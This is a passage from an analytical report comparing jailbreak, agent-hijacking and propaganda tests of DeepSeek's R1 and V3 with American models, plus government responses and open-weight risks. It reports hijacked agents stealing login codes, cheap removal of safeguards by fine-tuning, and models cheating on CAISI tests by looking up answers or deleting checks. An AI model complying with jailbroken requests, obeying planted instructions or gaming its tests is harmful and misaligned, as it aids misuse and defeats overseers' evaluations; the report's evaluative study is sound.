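Within weeks of R1's release, several research groups sent it harmful requests and counted how often it complied. This directly tested OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek's models gave harmful help more readily than others. Most groups found R1's safeguards weaker than those of the leading American models, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which models they compared it with.

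These tests covered R1 and V3 as they were in early 2025. DeepSeek has since replaced both, and government testers, including CAISI, have examined newer versions. *Security Stress Test* reports that V4-Pro's safeguards failed too.

### Fifty requests and no refusals

The best-known result came out on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, and Fortune (2025) reported it that weekend. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania randomly chose 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each one, a program searched for a jailbreak that would make R1 comply. According to Cisco, the program succeeded all 50 times, and the test cost less than $50.

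The researchers ran the same attack on other models. OpenAI's o1 complied with 26% of the requests and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 36%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But Llama 3.1, an open model from the American company Meta, complied with 96%, as Futurism pointed out. A commenter on Cisco's post put the figure for GPT-4o at 86%.

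R1 complied with all 50 requests and Llama with 48 (96%), a gap too small to show a real difference between them in a sample of this size. The gap between R1 and o1, which complied with 13, is too large to be luck. The score counts a request as a failure if the program found any jailbreak that worked, so it measures how well a model resists a persistent attacker, not how it responds to an ordinary user who asks once.

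Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have damaged R1's safety. Its test gives little support for this, because Llama 3.1 did almost as badly, though it wasn't a reasoning model and its developer wasn't short of money. Cisco also advised businesses to use third-party protective software, which Cisco sells.

### The comparison with o3-mini

R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini in a test by Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*. OpenAI had given the researchers, who came from two Spanish universities, early access to o3-mini through a safety-testing programme. Their software wrote 1,260 unsafe prompts on 14 subjects, using different writing styles and methods of persuasion. The researchers checked by hand every answer that an AI grader had marked as unsafe or uncertain, and confirmed 15 unsafe answers from o3-mini (1.2%)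 and 151 from R1 (12%). R1's unsafe answers were also more clearly unsafe and often more detailed.

The comparison was uneven, however, because the researchers' hardware could not run the full R1. They instead tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 without using reinforcement learning, so it had missed the stage of R1's training that rewarded harmlessness.

By contrast, Arrieta and colleagues tested o3-mini through OpenAI's servers, where a filter rejected 565 of the prompts (44.8%), apparently before they reached the model. The researchers could not switch the filter off, and they counted each rejection as a safe answer. Of the 695 prompts that got through, o3-mini answered about 2.2% unsafely. Without the filter, it would have matched R1's total of unsafe answers only if it had also answered 24% of the rejected prompts unsafely. This is possible, because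 the filter presumably stopped the worst prompts, but it would be a poor result for a model that did so well on the others.

Older OpenAI models make for a fairer comparison, because the same team had tested them on the same prompts before OpenAI introduced this filter. The AI grader flagged 161 answers from R1 and 79 from GPT-4o, a ratio of about two to one rather than ten to one. GPT-3.5 seems to have done worse than R1.

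### Tests built on China's own safety standard

Western researchers and the Chinese government don't entirely agree on what counts as harmful. China's standard for generative AI services covers discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights, but also content that contradicts "core socialist values". Two Chinese groups based tests on this standard.

*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) is a study by researchers at the telephone company China Unicom, who asked all their questions in Chinese. On multiple-choice questions about which content was risky, V3 was right 84% of the time and R1 71%. The best of the other Chinese models, an older one from Alibaba, reached 91%. When asked risky questions directly, R1 refused 68% of the time and V3 60%. V3 gave harmful answers 0.4% of the time, and R1 gave none.

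These scores partly measure political obedience. R1 refused 94% of the questions that touched on official values but only 32% of those about discrimination. One multiple-choice question was whether someone who posts evidence that a disputed reef belongs to the Philippines is inciting secession. R1 chose neither answer and restated Beijing's claim to the South China Sea. The researchers described this response as safe.

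*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, March 2025) tested R1 and V3 with 3,100 questions drawn from the same standard, in both Chinese and English, and 1,000 more that used jailbreaks. It concluded that DeepSeek's models firmly refuse direct harmful requests, but that their safeguards fail under jailbreaks and that they produce more harmful content in English than in Chinese.

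The paper's own figures don't support its conclusion about direct requests, at least for R1. In English, R1 gave unsafe answers 54% to 69% of the time, depending on the category. In Chinese, the range was 15% to 28%. The conclusion fits V3 better, since its highest rate of unsafe answers in either language was 21%.

R1 also accounts for almost all of the gap between languages. The researchers report an average gap of 21.7 percentage points, but R1's was about 40 points and V3's less than four. This may be because R1's brief safety training concentrated on Chinese, the language that matters to Chinese regulators. But in DeepSeek's own test of 50 languages, reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 was not especially weak in any of them, so part of the gap may come from the choice of questions.

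Under jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe answers to roughly 80% to 95% of the questions. V3 did worse, with rates of 95% to 100% in many categories. Chinese models as a group were not this weak. Tencent's Hunyuan gave unsafe answers to an average of 1.9% of the same questions. However, Tencent, unlike DeepSeek, had not published its model's weights, and it may have run filters around the model.

### What DeepSeek measured itself

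DeepSeek published some of the worst figures about R1. A later version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* contains a long safety report. The company's researchers wrote 1,120 questions for it, half in Chinese and half in English, on subjects such as crime, discrimination and physical harm. They asked each question directly, then combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak texts. GPT-4o graded the answers as safe, unsafe or refused.

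| System | Unsafe when asked directly | Unsafe under jailbreak | Refused under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's service filters | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3, weights alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with DeepSeek's service filters | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba, open weights) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
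| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

The service's filtering software first compares each user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3, which checks it against 11 written rules. The service can then withdraw the answer. One rule covers violence and terrorism, another covers cybercrime and dangerous materials, and another requires answers to respect "local policies, laws, and regulations".

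Without these filters, which downloaded copies lack, R1 gave unsafe answers under jailbreak attacks 20 times as often. DeepSeek advises developers who offer R1 to the public to build a similar system. This is sensible advice for a business that wants to protect its customers, but someone who downloads R1 to misuse it has no reason to follow it.

The comparison between companies is uneven in the opposite direction from the o3-mini test. DeepSeek scored the American models with their makers' filters running, so the fair comparison is with the filtered version of R1. That version gave fewer unsafe answers under jailbreak than any American model in the table, but only because it refused almost everything. DeepSeek designed both the filters and the attacks, so an outsider using different attacks might get through more often.

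The same paper describes R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions, where R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time and GPT-4o 22.0%. But with jailbreaks the rates were 85.9% and 30.4%, which are not comparable even allowing for OpenAI's filters.

DeepSeek also plays down R1's result on HarmBench, where only 35% of its unfiltered answers were safe. It says R1 did badly mainly on copyright, for example by writing out song lyrics on request. But copyright can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate test of 200 direct HarmBench requests that left it out, R1 still gave harmful answers to 30%, compared with 18% for V3. On chemical and biological weapons and drugs, the rates were 46% for R1 and 4% for V3. Those percentages imply only about 28 requests, with 13 harmful answers from R1 and one from V3, but that is still a large difference.

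### Anthropic's bioweapons test

In February 2025 Dario Amodei described a more worrying test to ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider. Anthropic checks whether models will produce information about biological weapons that isn't on Google and is hard to find in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information.

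In that interview, he did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, how many questions it had asked, how it had graded the answers or what other models had scored. He also argued for tighter export controls in the same interview. His claim is plausible because R1 often gave harmful answers to chemical and biological requests, but readers can't judge the size of the problem without the missing details.

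Amodei also said he did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", though he thought they might become so later that year or the next. A model can answer every question about a weapon and still get the science wrong or leave out the hardest steps. HarmBench scores also don't capture this, since they record whether a model complied, not how much its answer would have helped. The danger from missing safeguards therefore grows as models become more knowledgeable. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly reports that the better a model reasons, the more harm its unsafe answers could do.

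### R1 among other open and American models

A later Cisco study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), allows a better comparison because it compared DeepSeek with other companies' downloadable models. It tested eight open models, first with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could keep trying.

| Open model | Successful attacks, single prompt | Successful attacks, conversation |
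|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 17% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 13% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 80% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6% | 54% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu AI, now Z.ai) | 7% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15% | 26% |

V3.1 was weak, but so were models from France, the United States and another Chinese company. Gemma's good result needs some caution because Gemma is very small, and a model can look safe only because it isn't capable enough to give a harmful answer. Ying and colleagues saw this with a DeepSeek model that reads images. It often answered their attacks with meaningless strings of words, which the AI grader counted as safe.

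Closed American models vary just as much. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Attacks through conversation succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, depending on the model (SiliconANGLE, 2026). These models are newer than R1 and the figures are not directly comparable, but at least one American company was selling a closed model that failed to resist most such attacks.

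The ranking can also change with the method of attack. According to *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), DeepSeek's models did considerably worse than OpenAI's in most subject areas, but OpenAI's were slightly easier to break with one automated technique for rewording requests. A percentage from one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence for ranking two companies.

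### Effort, open weights and reasoning training

A high rate of unsafe answers can mean that a developer put little effort into safety, that it chose to publish the model's weights, or that training the model to reason weakened its refusals. People who cite these tests against DeepSeek usually assume the first.

There is good evidence that DeepSeek put little effort into making R1 safe. R1's training included harmlessness rewards only near the end, and Chang and colleagues observed that DeepSeek's technical report on V3 did not discuss safety, though neither did Alibaba's or Mistral's reports on their models. But DeepSeek also built filters for its own service, measured how badly R1 did without them and published the result. The company seems to have put more work into what users of its website would see than into the model itself. That may reflect Chinese rules on public AI services as much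 as concern about misuse.

Publishing the weights explains the missing filters, but it doesn't explain why R1's built-in refusals were so weak. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-20b, and attacks on it succeeded half as often as attacks on V3.1. A test that compares downloaded R1 with a hosted American model therefore measures the combined effect of a deliberate release decision and the quality of the training.

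The effect of reasoning training is harder to isolate. Researchers have compared R1 with V3 as a guide, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model.

| Test | Unsafe answers, V3 | Unsafe answers, R1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's questions, direct | 18% | 25% |
| DeepSeek's questions, jailbreak | 36% | 86% |
| HarmBench without copyright, direct | 18% | 30% |
| Ying and colleagues, direct, Chinese (average) | 9% | 22% |
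| Ying and colleagues, direct, English (average) | 13% | 62% |
| Ying and colleagues, jailbreak | 95–100% in many categories | Roughly 80–95% |
| Zhang and colleagues, direct, Chinese | 0.4% | 0% |

R1 was less safe in five of the seven rows. The two jailbreak tests gave contradictory results for V3, probably because they used different attacks. DeepSeek combined questions and jailbreak texts at random, while Ying's team had safety experts revise the attacks. V3 may have resisted only DeepSeek's cruder attacks.

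Part of R1's disadvantage comes from its written reasoning, which users can read and which graders often count as part of the answer. On HarmBench, DeepSeek rated 67% of V3's unfiltered answers as safe and 35% of R1's. When it graded only R1's final answers, the figure rose to 58%, so about 23 of the 32 points between the models came from R1's reasoning. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* likewise reports that R1's reasoning was more dangerous than its conclusions. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from users, so tests of o1 could not count harmful material there. Whether harmful material appears in the reasoning or the final answer matters a good deal when comparing two companies' safety training, but makes no difference to someone looking for dangerous information.

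Reasoning training may also weaken a model's existing safeguards. The same paper found that a model distilled from R1 was less safe than the safety-trained model it started as. Alibaba's QwQ, an open reasoning model, gave unsafe answers to Ying and colleagues' direct questions in Chinese even more often than R1 did, averaging 27%, while Alibaba's ordinary model Qwen-Max averaged 4%.

Still, reasoning models are not necessarily unsafe. o1 resisted DeepSeek's jailbreaks better than any other American model in the comparison, although OpenAI's filters helped it. Comparing R1 with V3 also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. DeepSeek built R1 from the raw V3-Base rather than the finished V3, so R1 never had V3's full safety training to lose. A proper experiment would give two copies of one base model the same safety training and add reasoning training to only one. None of these studies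 did that. Most likely, reasoning training created new ways to misuse the model, and DeepSeek did too little afterwards to prevent them.

### Why these scores say little about losing control

Jailbreak tests measure misuse, or whether a model will help someone who wants to do harm. In the break-even formula, r is the risk of catastrophe if the rival finishes first, and much of that risk comes from losing control of a system far more capable than R1.

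Misuse and loss of control can occur separately. When R1 explains how to commit a crime, it is following instructions, which is close to the opposite of escaping control. A model that does whatever anyone asks fails every jailbreak test, but its developer can still correct it or switch it off. Refusing every harmful request doesn't show that a model is controllable, because it might have learned only what testers reward and might behave quite differently once it controls real tools and nobody is checking.

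In his message to DeepSeek, Amodei urged its engineers to take concerns about "AI system autonomy" seriously, but the evidence he offered was the bioweapons test, which concerns misuse. He then named autonomy and misuse as separate issues. Tests of autonomy would measure whether a model cheats, conceals mistakes or evades restrictions during long tasks with real tools. They would also cover how closely the developer monitors its own systems and whether the developer would stop after a warning.

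Jailbreak results are still slightly relevant to r. If R1 stops refusing a request when someone rewords it, its training probably taught it to recognise certain kinds of request rather than to avoid harm in general. A more powerful system trained in the same way might behave well only in situations that resemble its training. A company that releases a model with weak safeguards when little is at stake may also do so when the stakes are higher.

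Careful companies also release models that are easy to jailbreak, so R1's test results should change anyone's view of DeepSeek only slightly. Suppose that 90% of developers who would be reckless with a truly dangerous system would release a model as easy to jailbreak as R1, and that 60% of careful developers would too. Someone who initially thought DeepSeek was equally likely to be reckless or careful would then raise the chance that it is reckless from 50% to 60%.

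The fear about less cautious rivals is justified only if DeepSeek would also be more dangerous than the leading American company would be at full speed. R1 was far worse at resisting jailbreaks than OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude, and about level with Meta's Llama 3.1. Even on this narrow measure, how much worse it would be for DeepSeek to finish first depends on which American company it would overtake.

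## What governments found and what they did

On 30 September 2025, eight months after R1 came out, the US government's AI testing body, CAISI, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. The American ones were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss (whose weights OpenAI had published), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described the comparison as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against American frontier models.

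### Performance and price

CAISI found the best American model ahead of V3.1 on almost every benchmark. In December 2025 CAISI published these scores, which give the percentage of tasks each model solved:

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| Exploiting known software flaws (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
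| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| Knowledge in many languages (MMMLU) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| Contest mathematics (SMT 2025) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| Contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

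According to CAISI, the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than DeepSeek's in software engineering and hacking. That figure is about right for software repair, but on the two hacking tests the difference was over 80%. In mathematics and science the American lead depended on GPT-5, since V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 on three of those tests. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss on six of the eight, so for someone who wanted a model to download, DeepSeek's was better at nearly everything except hacking.

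Some of the tests were small. Cybench has 40 tasks, and CAISI's version of CVE-Bench seems to have had only 15, so one CVE-Bench task is worth almost seven points. When CAISI later searched its logs for cheating, it found that GPT-5 had looked up solutions online in three Cybench attempts and that Opus 4 had fooled the scoring program on some CVE-Bench tasks. These may not be the runs used in the DeepSeek report. If they are, three attempts are too few to explain the 33-point gap on Cybench, but the gap on CVE-Bench is only four or five tasks, and cheating could account for part of it.

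CAISI found that one American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5-mini, performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. The comparison covered the full cost of completing a task, including retries and tool use, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. But the day before CAISI published, DeepSeek had released V3.2-Exp and cut its prices by more than half. If the new model needed about as many tokens as V3.1, it was already cheaper to use than GPT-5-mini by then.

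### Hijacking, jailbreaks and party narratives

CAISI built agents on each model and tested them in a simulated environment against hijacking attacks, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an agent from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed the attacker's instructions 12 times as often on average as agents based on American frontier models. Hijacked R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in the simulation.

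The ratio of 12 matters because the rates were not both tiny. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out a user's two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 wrote phishing emails 48% of the time when attacked, compared with 0% for the leading American model.

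CAISI also combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, and the American reference models answered 8%. Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights. This can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of the others. CAISI must have reached those through their makers' servers, where filters may have blocked some requests. The gap therefore probably exaggerates the difference in how well the companies trained their models to refuse.

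For the propaganda test, CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The rates were still fairly low. According to Ticong, V3.1's rate was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. In December, CAISI used a larger set of questions and found that R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, the highest rate of any Chinese model it had tested. CAISI warned against comparing the two sets of scores.

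The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) found that DeepSeek described Estonia's independence in 1991 fairly neutrally but gave evasive and ideological answers about recent events. According to CEPA, a think tank, when DeepSeek was asked about the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, it added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

### How far to trust CAISI's report

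The specialists who ran the tests were in a politically exposed position. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's published mission now includes helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI is the administration's term for AI).

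CAISI was more careful than Lutnick. It called the results preliminary, acknowledged known limitations in its measurements and said it was not endorsing any model, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* noted. It updated its summary on 20 November 2025 but did not say there what it had changed.

The angriest response came from Hartford, who makes "uncensored" open models and so has a stake in the debate. *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford points out that CAISI found no backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's weights. This is a useful reply to people who panicked over the headlines, but none of CAISI's main findings alleged a backdoor. He also accuses CAISI of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the weights on one's own computer, which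 doesn't. That difference matters for privacy, but running the weights locally doesn't protect against hijacking, because a local agent that obeys a malicious email can still give away its user's passwords.

Hartford makes a stronger point when he asks why CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and Mistral's. In Cisco's later tests, persistent attacks succeeded against these models at least as often as against V3.1. But he overlooks that CAISI did include one open American model, gpt-oss. He considers its larger version "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no figures, while Cisco's attacks on the smaller version succeeded half as often as those on V3.1. He also objects that some of CAISI's benchmarks are private, so nobody outside can repeat the tests. Keeping questions private stops developers from training on them, but it requires readers to trust CAISI.

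There is some reason for that trust. CAISI published evidence that American models had cheated on its tests, though doing so did not help the cause of American dominance. In 2026 it reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be harder to hijack and jailbreak than the other open Chinese models it had evaluated. Other groups had also found DeepSeek's models easy to jailbreak. If politics affected the report, it probably affected the choice of questions more than the answers. Hartford notes that CAISI looked for Chinese bias in American and Chinese models but never for American bias in either. CAISI also compared prices, which a body mainly worried about safety would have had little reason to do.

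### Which findings concern catastrophe

| CAISI's finding | Main concern | Relevance to a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker performance | Competition | Shows how far behind DeepSeek was, not how careless |
| Higher price | Trade | None |
| Agent hijacking | Security of users and businesses | Slight now, greater if agents run important systems |
| Jailbreaks | Misuse | Grows as models become able to help with serious attacks |
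| Party narratives | Censorship and influence | None for accidents, but matters to people who fear an authoritarian lead |
| Rapid adoption | Trade and influence | Spreads whatever weaknesses the models have |

Only the jailbreak finding directly concerns large-scale harm, and like the HarmBench scores, it measures whether the model complied, not how useful its answers were. CAISI's main findings on DeepSeek did not mention biological weapons, the subject of Anthropic's alarming test in February. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. It added that anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can get around its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks. So even an excellent jailbreak score would make a future DeepSeek model only a little less useful to a determined criminal.

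Nothing in the main findings concerned loss of control either. The nearest evidence comes from CAISI's search for cheating, because an agent that games a test is doing something its makers did not intend. All the models that CAISI named as cheating successfully were American. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 found answers online, and o4-mini passed some software tests by removing checks from the code or adding special cases. DeepSeek's R1-0528, GPT-5 and Opus 4 tried and failed to edit the test files on one or two tasks. This doesn't mean DeepSeek's models are better behaved, since weaker agents are also worse at cheating. Still, comparing the two countries' models on this kind of behaviour might have given quite different results from comparing them on jailbreaks.

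### The House Select Committee's report

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published its findings in *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April 2025, five months before CAISI published its own. The report calls DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" on four grounds: spying, censorship, copying and chips.

The spying charge concerns DeepSeek's app and website, which collect users' chats, device details and typing patterns. DeepSeek acknowledges in its privacy policy that it sends this data to China, where the law can compel companies to share it with the state. Security researchers also found code linking the login page to China Mobile, a state-owned company banned from operating in the United States. The House Select Committee on the CCP concedes that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed".

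Its most striking claim about censorship is that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed answers on politically sensitive topics 85% of the time. The figure comes from a test by Webster, an engineer at the AI security company Promptfoo, who wrote prompts on topics the Chinese Communist Party was likely to want censored. The test is good evidence that the censorship exists, but an ordinary user would meet it far less often.

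The committee cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, and describes tens of thousands of them as restricted. The breakdown by type makes this less damning, because only 10,000 were H100s, the one type listed that DeepSeek could never have bought legally.

Of the charges against DeepSeek, copying matters most to the question of a slowdown. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. It also saw similarities between R1's reasoning and that of its own models. The committee thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to build its model. If so, R1 depended more on American models than DeepSeek has admitted, and an American pause would have slowed DeepSeek as well. But the evidence is in the committee's files,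 and OpenAI was an interested party. The committee called the copying "unlawful", but the rule it quoted is from OpenAI's terms of use.

Most of the committee's recommendations were about chips. It wanted wider export controls, closer tracking of buyers, and limits on remote access to American chips, which Washington introduced 19 months later. It also wanted the federal government to stop buying Chinese models or allowing them on its devices. The committee mentioned dangerous capabilities only in its recommendations. It suggested that export rules describe AI models by what they can do, such as helping to create weapons, and that security agencies monitor China's progress towards AGI and prepare for it. In one clause, it asked agencies to evaluate frontier models for safety and security. The committee mainly feared that China would surprise America with a powerful system, and hardly discussed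 whether such a system might escape Chinese control.

### Bans on the app

By the time the committee published, several governments had already restricted DeepSeek.

| Authority | Date in 2025 | Measure | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | 24 January | Told personnel not to use DeepSeek | Security and ethical concerns about its origin and use |
| Italy's data protection authority | 30 January | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Inadequate answers about what it collected and where it kept it |
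| Taiwan | 31 January | Barred public agencies from using it | Leaks of information to China |
| Texas | 31 January | Banned it from state devices | Data harvesting by the Chinese state |
| NASA | 31 January | Barred it from agency devices and networks | Servers outside the United States |
| Australia | 4 February | Removed it from government devices | National security |
| New York State | 10 February | Banned it from state devices | Surveillance and censorship |
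| South Korea's privacy regulator | 15 February | Had new downloads of the app suspended | Breaches of privacy law |
| Berlin's data protection commissioner | 27 June | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal | Unlawful transfer of data to China |

The authorities cited privacy, espionage or national security in every case, and censorship as well in one. They could have taken almost all of these measures against a Chinese photo-sharing app. None of them acted because R1 might help someone make a weapon, or because DeepSeek lacked a plan for controlling more powerful systems.

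The bans are weak evidence of how dangerous the authorities thought DeepSeek's models were. Data protection regulators can enforce little besides data protection law. Italy's regulator acted within days because DeepSeek's companies had told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. In January 2025 hardly any government had the legal power to stop a company from releasing a model because it was dangerous, and R1 was probably not capable enough to justify using such a power. The bans are therefore also poor evidence of whether r, the risk if the rival finishes first, is high or low.

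South Korea's case shows that outside pressure could change DeepSeek's behaviour when a regulator had a specific complaint and some control over access to its market. The country's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance without the users' consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to South Korean stores on 28 April. Berlin's data protection commissioner had less success. In May she asked DeepSeek to bring its data transfers into line with European law or withdraw the app. DeepSeek did neither, so she turned to Apple and Google.

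R1's weights remained available despite these measures. An Italian who could no longer use the app could still download the model or use it through another company. This is better for privacy, because the data need not go to China, but if anything it makes misuse easier, because the user avoids the filters that stopped most jailbreaks on DeepSeek's own service.

Supporters of a wider American ban could now cite CAISI's report. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Axios he hoped it would win support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. By October 2026 attention had shifted from officials' phones to private companies. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reported that regulators worried businesses were taking on serious risks without realising it. In November two House committee chairs made a similar complaint about American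 firms.

### The blacklisting that did not happen

The strongest measure Washington considered was adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to send a listed company any goods, software or technology, and the government usually refuses. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, but the department never published the listing. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported this on 16 June 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter.

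The known case against DeepSeek again concerned China's power, not the safety of DeepSeek's models. A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get advanced American chips illegally through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Reuters reported no evidence for this beyond the official's word.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing, according to Reuters' sources. The backlog had grown to more than 100 companies, including the memory-chip maker CXMT and suppliers of Russian drones. The government had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, complained that trade policy was "overshadowing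 the use of a critical national security tool". In China, *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), published by the state-owned Global Times, called the delay, if true, "a positive signal". A foreign ministry spokesman repeated Beijing's objection to such lists.

Putting DeepSeek on the US Entity List would have done it limited harm. The company already could not legally import Nvidia's best chips, and the list restricts what Americans may send to a company but does not stop them from downloading its models. A listing would mainly have deterred suppliers and intermediaries from helping DeepSeek get around the existing controls.

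In November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, but not DeepSeek (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). It cited a "significant risk" that the firms were involved, or would become involved, in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. The department did not claim in its rule that any diversion had taken place.

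The delay weakens the argument that DeepSeek is a reason to give up American safety rules. If the administration had thought DeepSeek might soon build something catastrophic, it probably would not have set aside a listing its own committee had approved just to keep trade relations calm. Officials may not have thought the danger was urgent. Or they may have thought it was, but had little room to act because of China's hold over the rare earth minerals that American carmakers and defence firms need. In that second case, a leader that relies on export controls to protect it during a slowdown can't assume its government will be free to use them.

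## What the release of open weights changed

A lab that publishes its models' weights can enable harm even if it never catches up with the leader, because a criminal needs only a model good enough for the crime. The risk of misuse therefore depends on when a model with dangerous abilities can first be downloaded.

### Why nobody can undo a release

DeepSeek cannot recall downloaded copies of R1, and those copies lack the filters on its own service. People who have the weights can also change the model. A model refuses a request because its training made a refusal the most likely reply. If someone trains it further on examples of complying with such requests, it refuses less often but keeps most of its knowledge.

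On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP published a joint report on Chinese open models. They estimated that stripping the safeguards from one of these models costs a few thousand dollars in computing. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 cost roughly a thousand times as much.

Western companies used the same freedom to alter R1. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer questions that the original censored. Two months later Microsoft published MAI-DS-R1, which it had trained both to answer such questions and to give fewer harmful answers. About a week after R1's release, Clément Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, counted more than 500 models derived from it, with 2.5 million downloads in total. Such counts include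 compressed copies that behave much like the original, so they don't measure how many people changed its safeguards. Open weights let other people repair R1 as well as damage it, but nobody could make users of the original switch to a repaired version.

The chairs also point out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling buyers where it came from. If someone later finds a flaw in the original, those buyers may never hear about it.

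Published model weights are as hard to take back as ordinary code, and the hacking tool ARTEX shows how little withdrawing code achieves. A Chinese security engineer published ARTEX in 2026 to help organisations find weaknesses in their own networks, and an attacker soon used it against South Korean banks. The engineer withdrew it on 8 October. The FBI warned in November that modified copies and a paid edition were still in use, and that one copy contained a backdoor, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

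### How long defenders had after Mythos Preview

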